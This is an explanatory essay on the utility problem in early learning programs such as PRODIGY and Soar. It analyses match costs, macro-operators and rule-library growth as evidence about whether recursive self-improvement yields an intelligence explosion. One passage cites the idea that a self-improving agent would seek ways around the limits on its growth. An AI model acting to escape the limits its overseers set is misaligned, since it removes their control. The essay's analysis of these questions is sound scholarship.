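# The utility problem as evidence about returns to recursive self-improvement

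## The utility problem and the argument for an intelligence explosion

In artificial intelligence, the utility problem is the finding that knowledge a program learns to improve its performance can make it perform worse. Researchers encountered it in the 1980s in programs that solved puzzles and planning tasks and stored rules drawn from their own solutions. The first few rules usually made such a program faster, but as more accumulated, it could slow down again and, in bad cases, become slower than before it had learned anything.

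The finding bears on a larger claim by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that a machine clever enough to design machines would design a cleverer one, which would design a cleverer one still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Programs that learned from their own problem solving were an early and very modest kind of self-improving machine. If their improvements eventually slowed them down more than they helped, self-improvement in general may have the same problem, or the problem may have been specific to the software of the 1980s.

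### Search, and three ways to shorten it

The programs treated a problem as a search. For example, a robot hand that can hold one block at a time might have to rearrange a few blocks on a table. From any arrangement the hand can make a few moves, each leading to a new arrangement with its own possible moves, so the possibilities form a tree. Solving the problem means finding a path through the tree from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. In the baseline model that Francis and Ram use in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, a solver with no guidance examines about bᵈ nodes, where b is the average number of choices at each node and d is the number of steps in the solution. With three choices per node, that is about 3¹⁰ = 59,049 nodes for a ten-step solution and more than half a million for a twelve-step one.

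One remedy is the control rule, a learned rule that determines which option the solver takes, avoids or prefers at a choice point. PRODIGY, a planning program from Carnegie Mellon University, had four kinds of choice point: which node of the tree to work on next, which goal to pursue there, which action to use for that goal, and which objects to apply the action to (Zito-Wolf 1991, *Book Review*). PRODIGY acquired its control rules by explanation-based learning, which needs only one solved example because the program already has a description of how its small world works. The program uses that description to prove why a choice succeeded or failed. It then drops every feature of the example that the proof did not use, a step in the general procedure that Ellman describes in *Explanation-Based Learning*.

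Suppose that block A sits on block B and the goal is for the hand to hold A. Two actions can put a block in the hand: PICK-UP, which lifts a block off the table, and UNSTACK, which lifts a block off another block. A solver without rules may try PICK-UP first, which requires A to be on the table. But to put A on the table, the hand must already be holding it, which was the goal. The solver abandons the branch, tries UNSTACK and succeeds in one step. The proof that PICK-UP could not work depends only on A being on another block, not on which blocks they are or what else is on the table. It therefore gives a general rule: if the goal is to hold a block, and that block is on another block, choose UNSTACK. With this rule, the solver avoids the failed branch for any pair of blocks. The PRODIGY Project wrote a rule of almost exactly this form by hand for its block-stacking domain.

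A macro-operator is a sequence of actions that the program stores and uses as a single action. For example, "unstack A from B, then put A on the table" could become one move. As Zito-Wolf puts it, control rules make the search tree narrower, while macro-operators make it shallower. But each macro also adds an option at every node. If two-step macros cover the whole solution to the earlier ten-step problem, the depth falls from ten to five. With one macro added to the three basic moves, the tree then has 4⁵ = 1,024 nodes, far fewer than the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 it has without macros. With six macros it has 9⁵ = 59,049 nodes, the same as without any, and with seven it has 100,000.

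Soar is an architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed as a basis for general intelligence. It learns by building chunks, which are rules it constructs automatically from the results of solving subproblems. When Soar's existing rules do not settle what to do next, it sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse. Ellman illustrates this with the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a square grid with one empty cell. Soar has no basis for choosing between left, up and down, so it tries a move out and finds that "left" brings the empty cell to its proper place. When the subgoal ends, a fixed procedure writes a new rule. The rule's conditions are the facts that Soar used in the subgoal and that existed before it, and its action is the subgoal's result. Variables replace the names of particular objects, so the chunk also applies to new boards, and Soar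 avoids the impasse the next time such a situation comes up.

### The utility problem

Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) stated in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that the cumulative benefit of control knowledge must exceed the cumulative cost of testing whether it applies. The cost of this testing is called the match cost. The utility of a learned item is the expected saving from having it minus the expected cost of having it, over the problems the system will meet. Suppose an unguided solver examines 1,000 nodes at one unit of work each, and learned rules cut this to 100 nodes but must be checked at every node. If checking takes less than nine units of work per node, learning makes the solver faster. At nine units the total work is again 1,000 units, and above nine the solver is slower than it was before learning. The saving is limited because the solver must still search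 at least the solution path, but the match cost on a machine that checks rules one after another keeps rising as the library grows. Francis and Ram call this "swamping", and they present their model as a simplified description of both PRODIGY and Soar.

Steven Minton, who built PRODIGY's learning component, named the utility problem. Holder, in *Unifying Empirical and Explanation-Based Learning by Modeling the Utility of Learned Knowledge*, later plotted its typical course for a simple planner that learned macro-operators. The planner's speed on a separate set of block-stacking problems rose erratically at first, then fell to about 67% of its peak by the end of the run. The exact percentage means little because, as Holder noted, letting the planner learn more macros can make it arbitrarily low.

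### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Written out in steps, with one assumption that he left unstated, his argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than any that people could design, and so better than itself.
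4. The new machine is a better designer in its turn, and by enough to make the next gain at least as easy as the last.
5. The gains therefore keep coming, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Step 4 is the premise at stake. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no argument for this. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument with explicit premises and called this one the most crucial. His name for it is the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. It could also fail because of diminishing returns. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation,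 then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the same premise to ask how much more cognitive ability a system gains when it reinvests the ability it has. He illustrates this with k, which in a nuclear chain reaction is roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below one, grows steadily if k is a little above one, and explodes if k is well above one. He says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds. He sets out rival positions in the debate and leans toward the one that predicts an explosion. Those who expect a k below one argue that on most interesting problems in computer science, exponentially more computing power yields only a linear gain in performance, so an AI working to improve itself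 would soon gain little from further effort.

### Increasing, constant, diminishing and negative returns

Returns are the gain in capability from a further unit of self-improvement effort. Take a system that starts with a capability of 100 and spends four equal units of effort on itself:

- Increasing returns: 110, 122, 137, 156 (gains of 10, 12, 15 and 19).
- Constant returns: 110, 120, 130, 140 (a gain of 10 each time).
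- Diminishing returns: 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75 (each gain half the one before).
- Negative returns, from the third unit on: 110, 114, 111, 99 (gains of 10 and 4, then losses of 3 and 12).

Step 4 of Good's argument requires constant or increasing returns. Diminishing returns would break it, though they would not necessarily cap total growth. If the first round of improvement gains 10 and each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 20. If each round instead gains 10 divided by its round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the gains also shrink, but the total grows without limit, at an ever slower rate.

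Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Critics can therefore dispute a finding of diminishing returns by questioning the scale. Negative returns are less open to this objection, because stretching or compressing a scale can make a small gain look large but cannot turn a loss into a gain. A planner that took longer after learning than before got worse on any scale of speed, so the only remaining question is whether speed was the right thing to measure.

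### Learning with a fixed method, and improving the method

PRODIGY became faster at planning without becoming better at learning. Its new rules changed what the planner did at choice points, while the procedure that turned a solved problem into a rule stayed as its programmers had written it. The same was true of Soar, whose developers, according to Ellman, hypothesized that chunking is a universal learning method. There was some weak feedback, since a faster solver gets to its next training example sooner, but the added speed does not improve the rule it draws from that example.

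Good's argument is about recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains also make it better at producing further gains. Chalmers says this requires a capacity whose growth goes along with proportionate (or greater) growth in the ability to create systems that have that capacity. Skill at programming might qualify, but speed at stacking blocks clearly does not. So the utility problem, as PRODIGY and Soar exhibited it, is evidence about what happens when a fixed learning method keeps adding to a store of learned knowledge. Neither program tried to improve its learning method, so their results don't show that step failing.

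How much this weakens the evidence is a matter of judgment. Yudkowsky observes that a heap of uranium bricks does not try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod, whereas a rational agent will look for a way around whatever limits its growth. PRODIGY could discard a rule that took too much time to match, but only its programmers could redesign its matching procedure. A system able to rewrite its learning method might treat matching time as another engineering problem. But it would also have to store and consult what it produced, and judge whether each change had helped. If it also rewrites the part that makes those judgments, an early mistake can spoil later ones. Good's fourth step assumes that a better designer would gain more from its changes than it lost to this extra work.

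### Three readings of the result

No one seems to have argued in print directly from the utility problem to the intelligence explosion. The people who studied PRODIGY and Soar wanted faster problem solvers. Those who write about the explosion have looked for evidence elsewhere, in human evolution, in the growth of computing power, in the record of chess programs. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* comes near the connection, since it counts diminishing returns, and the difficulty of measuring and testing an improved system, among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement. The inference itself has to be reconstructed from two separate literatures, and it can come out in three ways:

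1. Self-improvement has inherently negative returns: any system that goes on adding to itself will at some point pay more for its additions than they give back.
2. Self-improvement has inherently diminishing returns: the additions go on helping, but each helps less than the one before.
3. The result reflects only symbolic programs with costly matching and no learned evaluation signal, that is, no estimate, itself acquired from experience, of whether a change is worth keeping.

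The claim that returns are inherently negative is the strongest of these, and the theory of the utility problem does not support it in every case. In Francis and Ram's model, a learner that settles on a limited set of useful rules may never reach the point of swamping. The same may be true of a parallel machine whose match time grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, as long as its problems stay within a closed domain. Swamping is a risk for a learner that keeps adding rules indefinitely, as one that had to work in many domains might.

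LEX-II, an early explanation-based learner by Tom Mitchell and Paul Utgoff, is a better example of diminishing returns than PRODIGY. It learned rules of thumb for choosing which action to apply, and it improved for a while before further rules stopped making any difference. Ellman explains that by then the choice of which state to work on limited performance, and LEX-II's learning did not cover that choice. Because the range of things LEX-II could learn was fixed, it is hard to say whether returns would also have stopped in a system that could widen that range. As evidence from hardware, the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a philosophical case against the explosion points out that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that nobody supposes computers became 33 million times more intelligent. That comparison measures what a designer gains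 from more computing power, so it is little guide to what a system gains from knowledge it has made itself.

The researchers' own diagnosis gives some support to the view that the utility problem was peculiar to symbolic programs. Francis and Ram, in *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning*, blame the extra branching from macro-operators on poorly designed learning algorithms, which better design could presumably cure. But they regard the added time needed to search a growing memory as a direct consequence of the memory's growth. PRODIGY monitored each rule in use and discarded those that took more time than they appeared to save, though by a criterion that its designers had supplied. Holder found the same rise and fall in the accuracy of decision trees and small neural networks as in the speed of planners, and treated it all as one phenomenon. But the causes may differ. A neural network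 trained for too long loses accuracy because it has picked up patterns that do not hold outside its training examples, whereas every rule in a planner that has become very slow may be correct.

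## How learned knowledge can cost more than it saves

A control rule costs a little time whenever the solver checks it, and it saves time only when it applies. Whether it is worth having therefore depends on how often it applies as well as on how much search it avoids. According to Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, most earlier explanation-based learners did not weigh these costs and benefits. His own program, PRODIGY/EBL (PRODIGY with its explanation-based learning component), estimated the utility of each rule as

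utility = (average saving × application frequency) − average match cost

The average saving is the search time the rule avoids when it applies. The application frequency is the fraction of checks on which the rule applies, and the average match cost is the time one check takes.

Suppose checking whether a learned rule applies takes 0.01 units of time, and the rule saves 20 units whenever it applies. If it applies on one check in 1,000, it saves an average of 0.02 units per check, which is more than the check takes, so the program should keep it. If it applies on only one check in 5,000, the average saving is 0.004 units, which is less than the check takes, so the program runs faster without it even though the rule is just as correct.

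Before Minton, researchers mostly judged a learned rule by its form. Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge* describes the usual standard, called operationality. A rule met it if its conditions mentioned only basic facts that the program could presumably test quickly. Minton objected that a rule can meet this standard and still slow the program down, because the standard ignores how much computation the rule takes to run.

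Matching also takes longer for some rules than for others. A program that tests a rule's conditions in order can stop at the first false one, so a rule that fails on its first condition takes almost no time, while a rule that fails on the last of ten takes nearly as long as one that applies. Proofs tend to produce long lists of conditions. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the effectiveness of explanation based learning*, had already warned that explanation-based methods can generate complex expressions that are slow to use. PRODIGY therefore simplified each new rule before using it, a step its designers called compression.

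### The break-even size of a rule library

Minton's formula values one rule at a time. Francis and Ram do the same sum for a whole library. Let N be the number of states that the solver examines without rules, and n the smaller number that it examines with them. Let a be the cost of handling one state, and r the cost of checking the whole library at one state. Without rules, a problem costs N × a. With rules it costs n × (a + r), because the solver must now check the library at every state it visits. The rules save (N − n) × a, the cost of the states avoided, and add n × r. Learning has made the solver slower when

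n × r > (N − n) × a

On a machine that checks rules one after another, r is roughly the number of rules, K, times the cost c of checking one of them. The library then breaks even at

K = (a / c) × (N / n − 1)

Take a problem with three choices at each step and a solution eight steps long, so that an unguided solver examines 3⁸ = 6,561 states. Let handling a state cost 1 unit and checking a rule 0.01. The break-even point then depends on how much search is left once the rules have done their work:

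| States still searched | Rules at break-even |
|---|---|
| 3,280 (half) | 100 |
| 2,000 | 228 |
| 500 | 1,212 |
| 100 | 6,461 |
| 8 (the solution path alone) | about 82,000 |

A library of 1,000 rules that leaves 2,000 states to search takes 22,000 units of computation per problem, more than three times as much as searching with no rules. A library of the same size that guides the solver directly along the solution path takes 88 units, about a seventy-fifth of the unguided amount. So the quality of the guidance matters far more than the size of the library. A faster matching procedure would also help, since halving the computation per check doubles every figure in the right-hand column.

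The same numbers reproduce the rise and fall that Holder plotted. If the first 100 rules cut the search from 6,561 states to 2,000, the problem takes 2,000 × 2 = 4,000 units, almost 40% less than before. Suppose the learner then adds more rules that are correct but only repeat what the first 100 cover. Each adds 20 units. After 128 of them the problem takes 6,560 units, and one more makes the solver slower than it was before it learned anything.

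Returns in this example turn negative at the 101st rule, although the library as a whole remains a net benefit up to the 228th. A learner that compared its speed only with its starting speed would not detect a problem until it had lost all its gains. To stop at the right point, it would have to compare its speed before and after adding each rule.

Whether learned knowledge helps also depends on how often a program consults it. A case-based reasoner stores whole solutions to past problems, retrieves the one most like its new problem and adapts it step by step. It searches its library once per problem, whereas a control-rule solver checks its rules at every state. Stored cases do harm only when they add more than (N − n) × a to the work of that single retrieval. If adapting an old solution also takes 2,000 steps instead of 6,561, and each stored case adds 0.01 units to the retrieval, the library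 breaks even at 456,100 cases, compared with 228 rules for the control-rule solver.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward case-based reasoning. Francis and Ram assume that a step of adaptation takes about as much computation as an ordinary step, which may not be true. They also note that two learners may draw different numbers of items from the same examples, and that few researchers had systematically tested very large case libraries. Still, the direction of the effect is fairly clear, because growing overhead takes much longer to become ruinous when the program incurs it once per problem rather than thousands of times.

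Francis and Ram conclude that each utility problem comes from a specific interaction, such as the one between the size of a library and the time it takes to search it, and is not a general property of computation. This counts against the view that self-improvement has inherently negative returns, because a designer who has identified the interaction can try to change it. But it doesn't rule that view out, since they also hold that any intelligent system that learns can suffer from the utility problem. Retrieving less often moves the break-even point a long way but doesn't eliminate it.

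### Macro-operators and the wider tree

The time spent on matching depends partly on the machine, so Francis and Ram call the slowdown it causes an "architectural" utility problem. They distinguish it from "search-space" utility problems, which arise when learning changes the search itself and have little to do with hardware. Macro-operators can cause a search-space problem because they add branches to the search tree that would be there even if matching took no time.

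In the eight-step problem, suppose the solver learns four-step macros, two of which together make up the whole solution. With m macros added to the three basic moves, the solver examines (3 + m)² states. The macros reduce the search as long as there are fewer than 78 of them. At 78, the solver examines 81² = 6,561 states, as many as without macros.

This is a generous allowance, but it depends on the macros covering the solution completely. If a macro covers only four of the eight steps, the solver needs one macro and four basic moves, or five choices in all, and it examines (3 + m)⁵ states:

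- With one macro, 1,024 states.
- With two macros, 3,125 states.
- With three macros, 7,776 states, which is more than it examined before learning.

When the macros cover half the solution instead of all of it, the number the solver can hold and still search fewer states than it would without macros falls from 77 to two. If they cover none of it, even one macro makes the search larger, because the solution is still eight steps long but each step now has four options instead of three. That gives 4⁸ = 65,536 states, ten times the original search. A second useless macro brings the total to 390,625, about 60 times the original.

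A useless control rule, by comparison, adds 1% to the work of the original search in this example. Accumulating untested macros is therefore riskier than accumulating untested control rules, at least for a solver that tries every option blindly. The risk is usually smaller for real solvers, because a macro's preconditions exclude it from many states, and a solver that can estimate which options are promising may never explore the bad ones.

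A solver can gain that sense by learning control rules too. Zito-Wolf regards the two kinds of learning as complementary, since macros extend what a program can do and control rules guide its choice of what to do. But the program must then check those rules, so it again spends extra time on matching.

Minton compared his control rules with macro learning in PRODIGY, and the control rules did better in two of three domains. Zito-Wolf suspects that the comparison was unfair to macros. PRODIGY could express a macro only as a chain of preferences, which added a decision between consecutive steps. Other programs had achieved significant results with macros, so Minton's comparison is better evidence about macros in PRODIGY than about macros in general.

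### What PRODIGY's rules achieved

Minton randomly generated problems in three domains: block-stacking, a robot moving among rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems, then filtered them by their estimated utility in a settling phase. Minton then tested it on problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

Zito-Wolf reports that the learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times faster across all problems, close to what handwritten rules achieved. PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. It had derived the rest by proof from a correct description of the domain, but estimated that they took more time than they saved. This is perhaps the plainest evidence in the literature that a correct addition to a system doesn't necessarily improve it.

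Minton also examined what compression and the utility filter contributed. Zito-Wolf judges that both were critical to PRODIGY's performance, but gives no figure for either. The finished program thus mostly avoided the utility problem, although its filter was imperfect, and its overall returns from learning were positive. PRODIGY could be an example of failed self-improvement only without these two safeguards.

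The success should also be read cautiously because Minton arranged the training problems from easy to hard. He did this because the program was sensitive to their choice and order. It generally learned more useful rules from simpler problems, while long or complicated examples produced rules that were too specific to be of much use. A program that has to learn from whatever problems it encounters won't always have them so well chosen and ordered.

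The other reason is that Zito-Wolf looked in Minton's results for a speedup that grew with problem size and did not clearly find one, although some individual problems in the book do show this pattern. He could not tell whether the cause was the testing method, the presentation of the data or PRODIGY itself. Rules that really narrow the search tree should help more as problems get harder. Cutting the choices at each step from three to two, for example, makes an eight-step search about 26 times smaller and a sixteen-step search more than 650 times smaller. If the speedup instead stays at a factor of two or three however hard the problem, learning gave PRODIGY a one-off gain, which is much less than a gain that grows with difficulty.

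### Why some explanations yield poor rules

Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from choices that had failed or goals that had interfered with one another, and few came from successes. Etzioni (1990) argues in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that this is because PRODIGY/EBL depends on finding nonrecursive explanations of its own problem solving. An explanation is recursive if it proves something by way of another instance of the same thing.

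Suppose a block-stacking program must clear the bottom block of a tower. It has to remove the block above, but first it must clear that block, and so on up to the top. The proof repeats one step for each layer. A rule learned from a tower of three has conditions that describe three stacked blocks, so it does not fit a tower of four, which needs a longer rule. A program that works with towers of many heights therefore ends up with many rules, each of which applies to few problems. In Minton's formula, the application frequency falls while the match cost rises.

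By contrast, the failure of PICK-UP on a stacked block has a nonrecursive explanation. The proof is equally short for a tower of any height, so one short rule covers every case.

Zito-Wolf uses Etzioni's work to explain why learning from failure helped more than learning from success in Minton's results. In Minton's domains, explanations of success tended to be recursive and explanations of failure did not, so the advantage of learning from failure may be specific to those domains. Whether this kind of learning speeds up a program depends on the structure of the task, and a program that works well in one domain may accumulate narrow, slow-to-match rules in another. The slowdown then comes from a mismatch between the method and the task, which gives little reason to expect every learner to slow down.

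Etzioni also tested a prediction of his theory. If the useful rules come from short, nonrecursive proofs about the domain, a program should sometimes be able to find equally good rules by analysing the domain's description, without solving any training problems. Etzioni built such a program, STATIC, and it matched PRODIGY/EBL in each of Minton's domains. So in these domains, at least, PRODIGY could have worked out beforehand most of what it learned from solving problems.

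### How firm the speedups are

Experimenters in this field usually set a time limit on each problem, because an unguided search can run almost indefinitely. Alberto Segre and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that the choice of limit can affect the result. *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 1994) reproduces their made-up example of five problems. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the solver's total time rises from 2,500 seconds before learning to 2,975 after it, so learning seems to have done harm. With a limit of 3,000 seconds, the total falls from 4,500 to 3,613, and learning seems to have helped.

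The reversal comes mostly from the fifth problem. The solver takes 1,078 seconds to solve it after learning, just over the lower time limit, but before learning it has still not finished after 3,000 seconds. Under the lower limit, both runs time out, so the totals leave out the greatest benefit of learning. An apparent utility problem can therefore result from a time limit that is too short.

Etzioni and Etzioni went back to data that Oren Etzioni had collected on Minton's domains. Each set had about 100 problems, with a limit of 150 seconds per problem. The table gives the total time in seconds, with the number of problems that reached the limit in brackets:

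| Source of control rules | Block-stacking | Robot and rooms | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,182 (12) | 4,347 (18) | 4,391 (23) |
| PRODIGY/EBL | 139 (0) | 292 (0) | 1,262 (6) |
| STATIC | 47 (0) | 226 (0) | 685 (1) |
| Human experts | 46 (0) | 193 (0) | 948 (4) |

By these totals, PRODIGY/EBL's rules made the solver about 16 times faster at block-stacking, 15 times faster in the robot domain and 3.5 times faster at scheduling. Most of these gains are much larger than the factor of two or three in Zito-Wolf's account, and part of the difference may come from how unfinished problems were counted. In block-stacking, the unguided solver spent 1,800 of its 2,182 seconds on 12 problems it failed to finish and the other 382 on the problems it solved. PRODIGY/EBL solved the entire set in 139 seconds, so it was at least 2.7 times faster on the problems that both could solve. The rules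 helped by either measure, but no single estimate of the speedup is very reliable.

The table also shows that, at block-stacking, the solver took three times as long with PRODIGY/EBL's rules as with rules from human experts or STATIC. That gap is wider than Zito-Wolf implied in remarking that PRODIGY/EBL's rules came close to hand-written ones. PRODIGY/EBL's filter had removed many bad rules, but those it kept were still worse than the best available.

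To check which differences were more than luck, Etzioni and Etzioni devised tests that count every unfinished problem against the supposedly faster solver, so a longer time limit could not overturn a result that passes. In each of three domains, they compared STATIC's rules with no rules, STATIC's rules with PRODIGY/EBL's, and human experts' rules with PRODIGY/EBL's. On the more sensitive of their two tests, which takes account of the relative sizes of the differences, seven of the nine comparisons had p-values below 0.01. The other two were both in scheduling, where neither STATIC's rules nor the experts' were reliably better than PRODIGY/EBL's, and five problems accounted for STATIC's whole lead over PRODIGY/EBL.

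Etzioni and Etzioni report that most, but not all, of the speedups were statistically significant. Their nine comparisons leave out the one most relevant to Minton's claim, PRODIGY/EBL against the solver with no rules. Only raw totals are available for that comparison, but they differ enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

In scheduling, STATIC's rules made the solver more than six times faster overall than it was with no rules. Yet they made it faster on only 48 problems and slower on 41, with nearly all the rest tied. The speedups were large and the slowdowns were close to zero. Etzioni and Etzioni expected something like this, because the solver has to check its rules on every problem, but the rules can avoid little search on easy ones. If the test had included only the 41 problems that the rules slowed down, the same rules would have looked like a clear case of the utility problem.

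## Whether the cost belongs only to symbolic matching

Checking learned rules can become slow because one rule takes very long to match, or because there are thousands of rules that each match quickly. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* calls these the expensive-rule problem and the average growth effect. Better matching software largely removed the average growth effect in the programs researchers tested. The expensive-rule problem is harder to remove because it comes from what the rule language can express.

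### Why a single rule can be expensive

Five chunks were enough to make Soar's matching four times slower on a task called Magic-square. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured eight small Soar tasks before and after learning. They counted how many actions Soar took and, separately, how long it spent matching rules for each action:

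| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5× | 6.7× | 0.99 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2× | 17× | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5× | 17× | 0.85 |
| Magic-square | 5 | 6.6× | 25× | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6× | 1.1× | 10.3 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2× | 1.2× | 5.2 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1× | 1.8× | 5.2 |
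| Farmer | 14 | 11.1× | 2.2× | 5.0 |

Learning cut the number of actions in every task, but in the top four the matching took so much longer that Soar was no faster overall, or was slower. The main cause of the difference between tasks is the number of ways a rule's variables can fit the facts. The length of the chunks explains little of it, and the number of chunks does not explain it, since Farmer had 14 and Magic-square only five.

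In the Grid task, a program moves from point to point on a square grid. Suppose the goal is four steps away and the program stores its map as facts of the form "X is connected to Y", four for each point. Without learning, it compares four neighbours at each step. From its solution it learns a chunk, which is a rule to move to a point y if the current point connects to y, y to some z, z to some w, and w to the goal. There are four candidates for y, four for z for each y, and so on. The matcher therefore builds 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches in a single step, compared with four without the chunk.

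Most of this work is useless because the 256 routes lead to only 25 different points. Soar's matcher cannot stop at the first route that works, because it looks for every way a rule can apply. It also has no heuristics for skipping unpromising candidates.

A faster algorithm helps only to a limited extent. Tambe and colleagues wrote a program that found the best order in which to test a chunk's conditions. It reduced the computation needed to match the most demanding chunks by a factor of two to three, but ordering the conditions of one rule could take an hour. Matching a single rule of this kind is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. A parallel machine doesn't change this, because a long enough rule will exceed the capacity of any number of processors.

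### What a simpler rule language gains and loses

Tambe and colleagues instead restricted the language so that each attribute of an object could have only one value. A grid point's four neighbours, which could previously all be values of "connected", now need separate attributes, such as "above", "below", "left" and "right". A chunk learned from the same four-step solution now applies if going up, right, up and right leads to the goal. Each condition has one candidate, so the matcher builds four partial matches instead of 340. In general, the work of matching a chunk becomes proportional to its number of conditions.

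The new chunk also covers only one goal position relative to the starting point, while the old one covered every goal four steps away. Covering all 25 positions takes 25 chunks and about 100 partial matches, which is still less than a third of the old chunk's 340. The advantage grows quickly with distance. For goals eight steps away, one general chunk needs 87,380 partial matches, while the 81 narrow chunks that replace it need a total of 648.

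In the Eight-puzzle, 11 general chunks increased Soar's total running time from 28.7 to 34.6 seconds. With the restricted language, Soar needed 86 chunks for the same coverage, but they cut the time from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds. The experimenters chose the extra training problems by hand to fill gaps in coverage, so these figures leave out the computation a program would need to find such problems itself. Magic-square needed no extra problems. Soar learned five chunks in each language, and they slowed it down in the unrestricted language but made it more than four times faster in the restricted one.

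Restricting the language helps less when the map is a branching tree in which every route ends at a different place, because none of the general chunk's work is wasted. The restricted language then needs a separate chunk for every endpoint, and matching all of them takes as much work as matching the general one. The remaining advantage is that the work increases gradually, as the program meets new endpoints, instead of arriving with a single chunk.

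Expensive chunks seem to be rare. Tambe and colleagues found them in only these four tasks out of several dozen in the history of the Soar project. They are still the part of the utility problem most likely to extend beyond 1980s software, because any system that must find every instance of a general pattern faces the same combinatorics. A system that stops at one adequate match, or uses heuristics to choose where to search, can avoid much of the work, but it may miss a case in which its knowledge would have helped.

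### Dispatcher-Soar and ten thousand cheap rules

Restricting the language does not limit the number of rules. In the Grid task, 142 chunks that were each quick to match still roughly doubled the time per action when combined. At that rate a learner with tens of thousands of rules would be impractically slow, and in 1992 Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell set out to test this.

Their program, Dispatcher-Soar, had to get messages to the right people in an organization of 61, for example to everyone in marketing for a particular project. It looked up people and their lines of communication in an external database. The program started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 chunks while solving 200 randomly generated problems in sequence. About 38% of these chunks recorded answers from the database, and the rest helped to choose between methods or carry them out.

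Doorenbos and colleagues expected the effort of matching to rise steeply. They measured it by the number of partial matches that Soar created or removed per decision, which is one step of its problem solving. This number did not rise over the run, and if anything fell slightly. The total time per decision, however, started at 1.28 seconds and increased by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 chunks. They could not explain either result.

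To measure how much the chunks helped, they set aside ten probe problems and ran them at intervals with the chunks learned so far. By the end, the probe problems took a seventh as many decisions as at the start, but each decision took about 1.76 seconds instead of 1.28, or 37% longer. If the probe problems were typical in this respect, the net speedup was about fivefold (7 / 1.37), even with a library of 10,000 rules and no filter of the kind PRODIGY used.

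Only 10.3% of the chunks ever applied to a later problem. That figure understates their usefulness somewhat, because chunks from the last few problems had hardly any chance to apply, and others were not used because a chunk covering a larger part of the problem had applied first. Even so, a small minority of the chunks accounted for most of the benefit.

### Diminishing returns without negative ones

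The gains shrank steadily. The number of decisions on the probe problems followed a power law, so each doubling of experience cut it by about the same percentage. It fell sevenfold over 200 problems, which is between seven and eight doublings, so each doubling cut it by 22% to 23%. A problem that took 1,000 decisions at first would take about 184 after 100 problems and 143 after 200. The first hundred problems would therefore save about 816 decisions, and the second hundred about 41.

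Whether such a learner eventually slows down depends on its upkeep cost. Soar built a chunk about every 6.3 decisions throughout the run. If N is the number of problems solved, a reduction of 22% to 23% per doubling means that decisions per problem fall roughly as N⁻⁰·³⁷. The number of chunks then grows roughly as N⁰·⁶³, because shorter problems produce fewer of them. If the time per decision keeps rising in proportion to the number of chunks, it too will eventually grow as N⁰·⁶³, and the time per problem as

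N⁰·⁶³ × N⁻⁰·³⁷ = N⁰·²⁶

The exponent is positive, so the program eventually gets slower with experience. With Dispatcher-Soar's measured times, the slowdown would begin at around 40,000 chunks, far beyond the end of the run. If the time per decision stopped rising, the same program would keep getting faster, though by less and less. The learning curve is the same in both cases, so whether returns are diminishing or negative depends only on whether the time per decision keeps rising.

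### A hundred thousand rules

Doorenbos then extended the experiment well past that point. One of the programs in *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993) had learned 113,938 rules, more than any AI system before it. *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995) examined seven Soar programs with at least 100,000 learned rules each, including Dispatcher-Soar, two schedulers and several programs that learned to classify objects.

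All seven used Rete, a matching algorithm that Charles Forgy had developed for programs with a few hundred to somewhat more than a thousand rules. Rete saves work by storing partial matches, so that it only has to process facts that have changed. When several rules begin with the same conditions, it also tests those conditions only once.

This was not enough. In all seven programs, match time grew in proportion to the number of rules, by about a factor of ten between 10,000 and 100,000 rules. Earlier studies of hand-written programs had found no such growth. In those programs a changed fact was relevant to only 20 or 30 rules, whether the program had hundreds or thousands, probably because programmers divide a task into small parts and write a few rules for each. The learning programs did not organize their rules this way, and with 100,000 rules, an average fact was relevant to around 10,000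 of them.

A simplified version of one classifier shows what took the time. Suppose objects have six features with ten possible values each, and the program has learned a rule for every combination, a million in all. When it learns that the sixth feature of an object has the value 2, Rete visits the 100,000 rules that mention this value. At most one of them can apply, because the others require different values for the first five features. Each wasted visit takes only a few machine instructions, but there are 99,999 of them.

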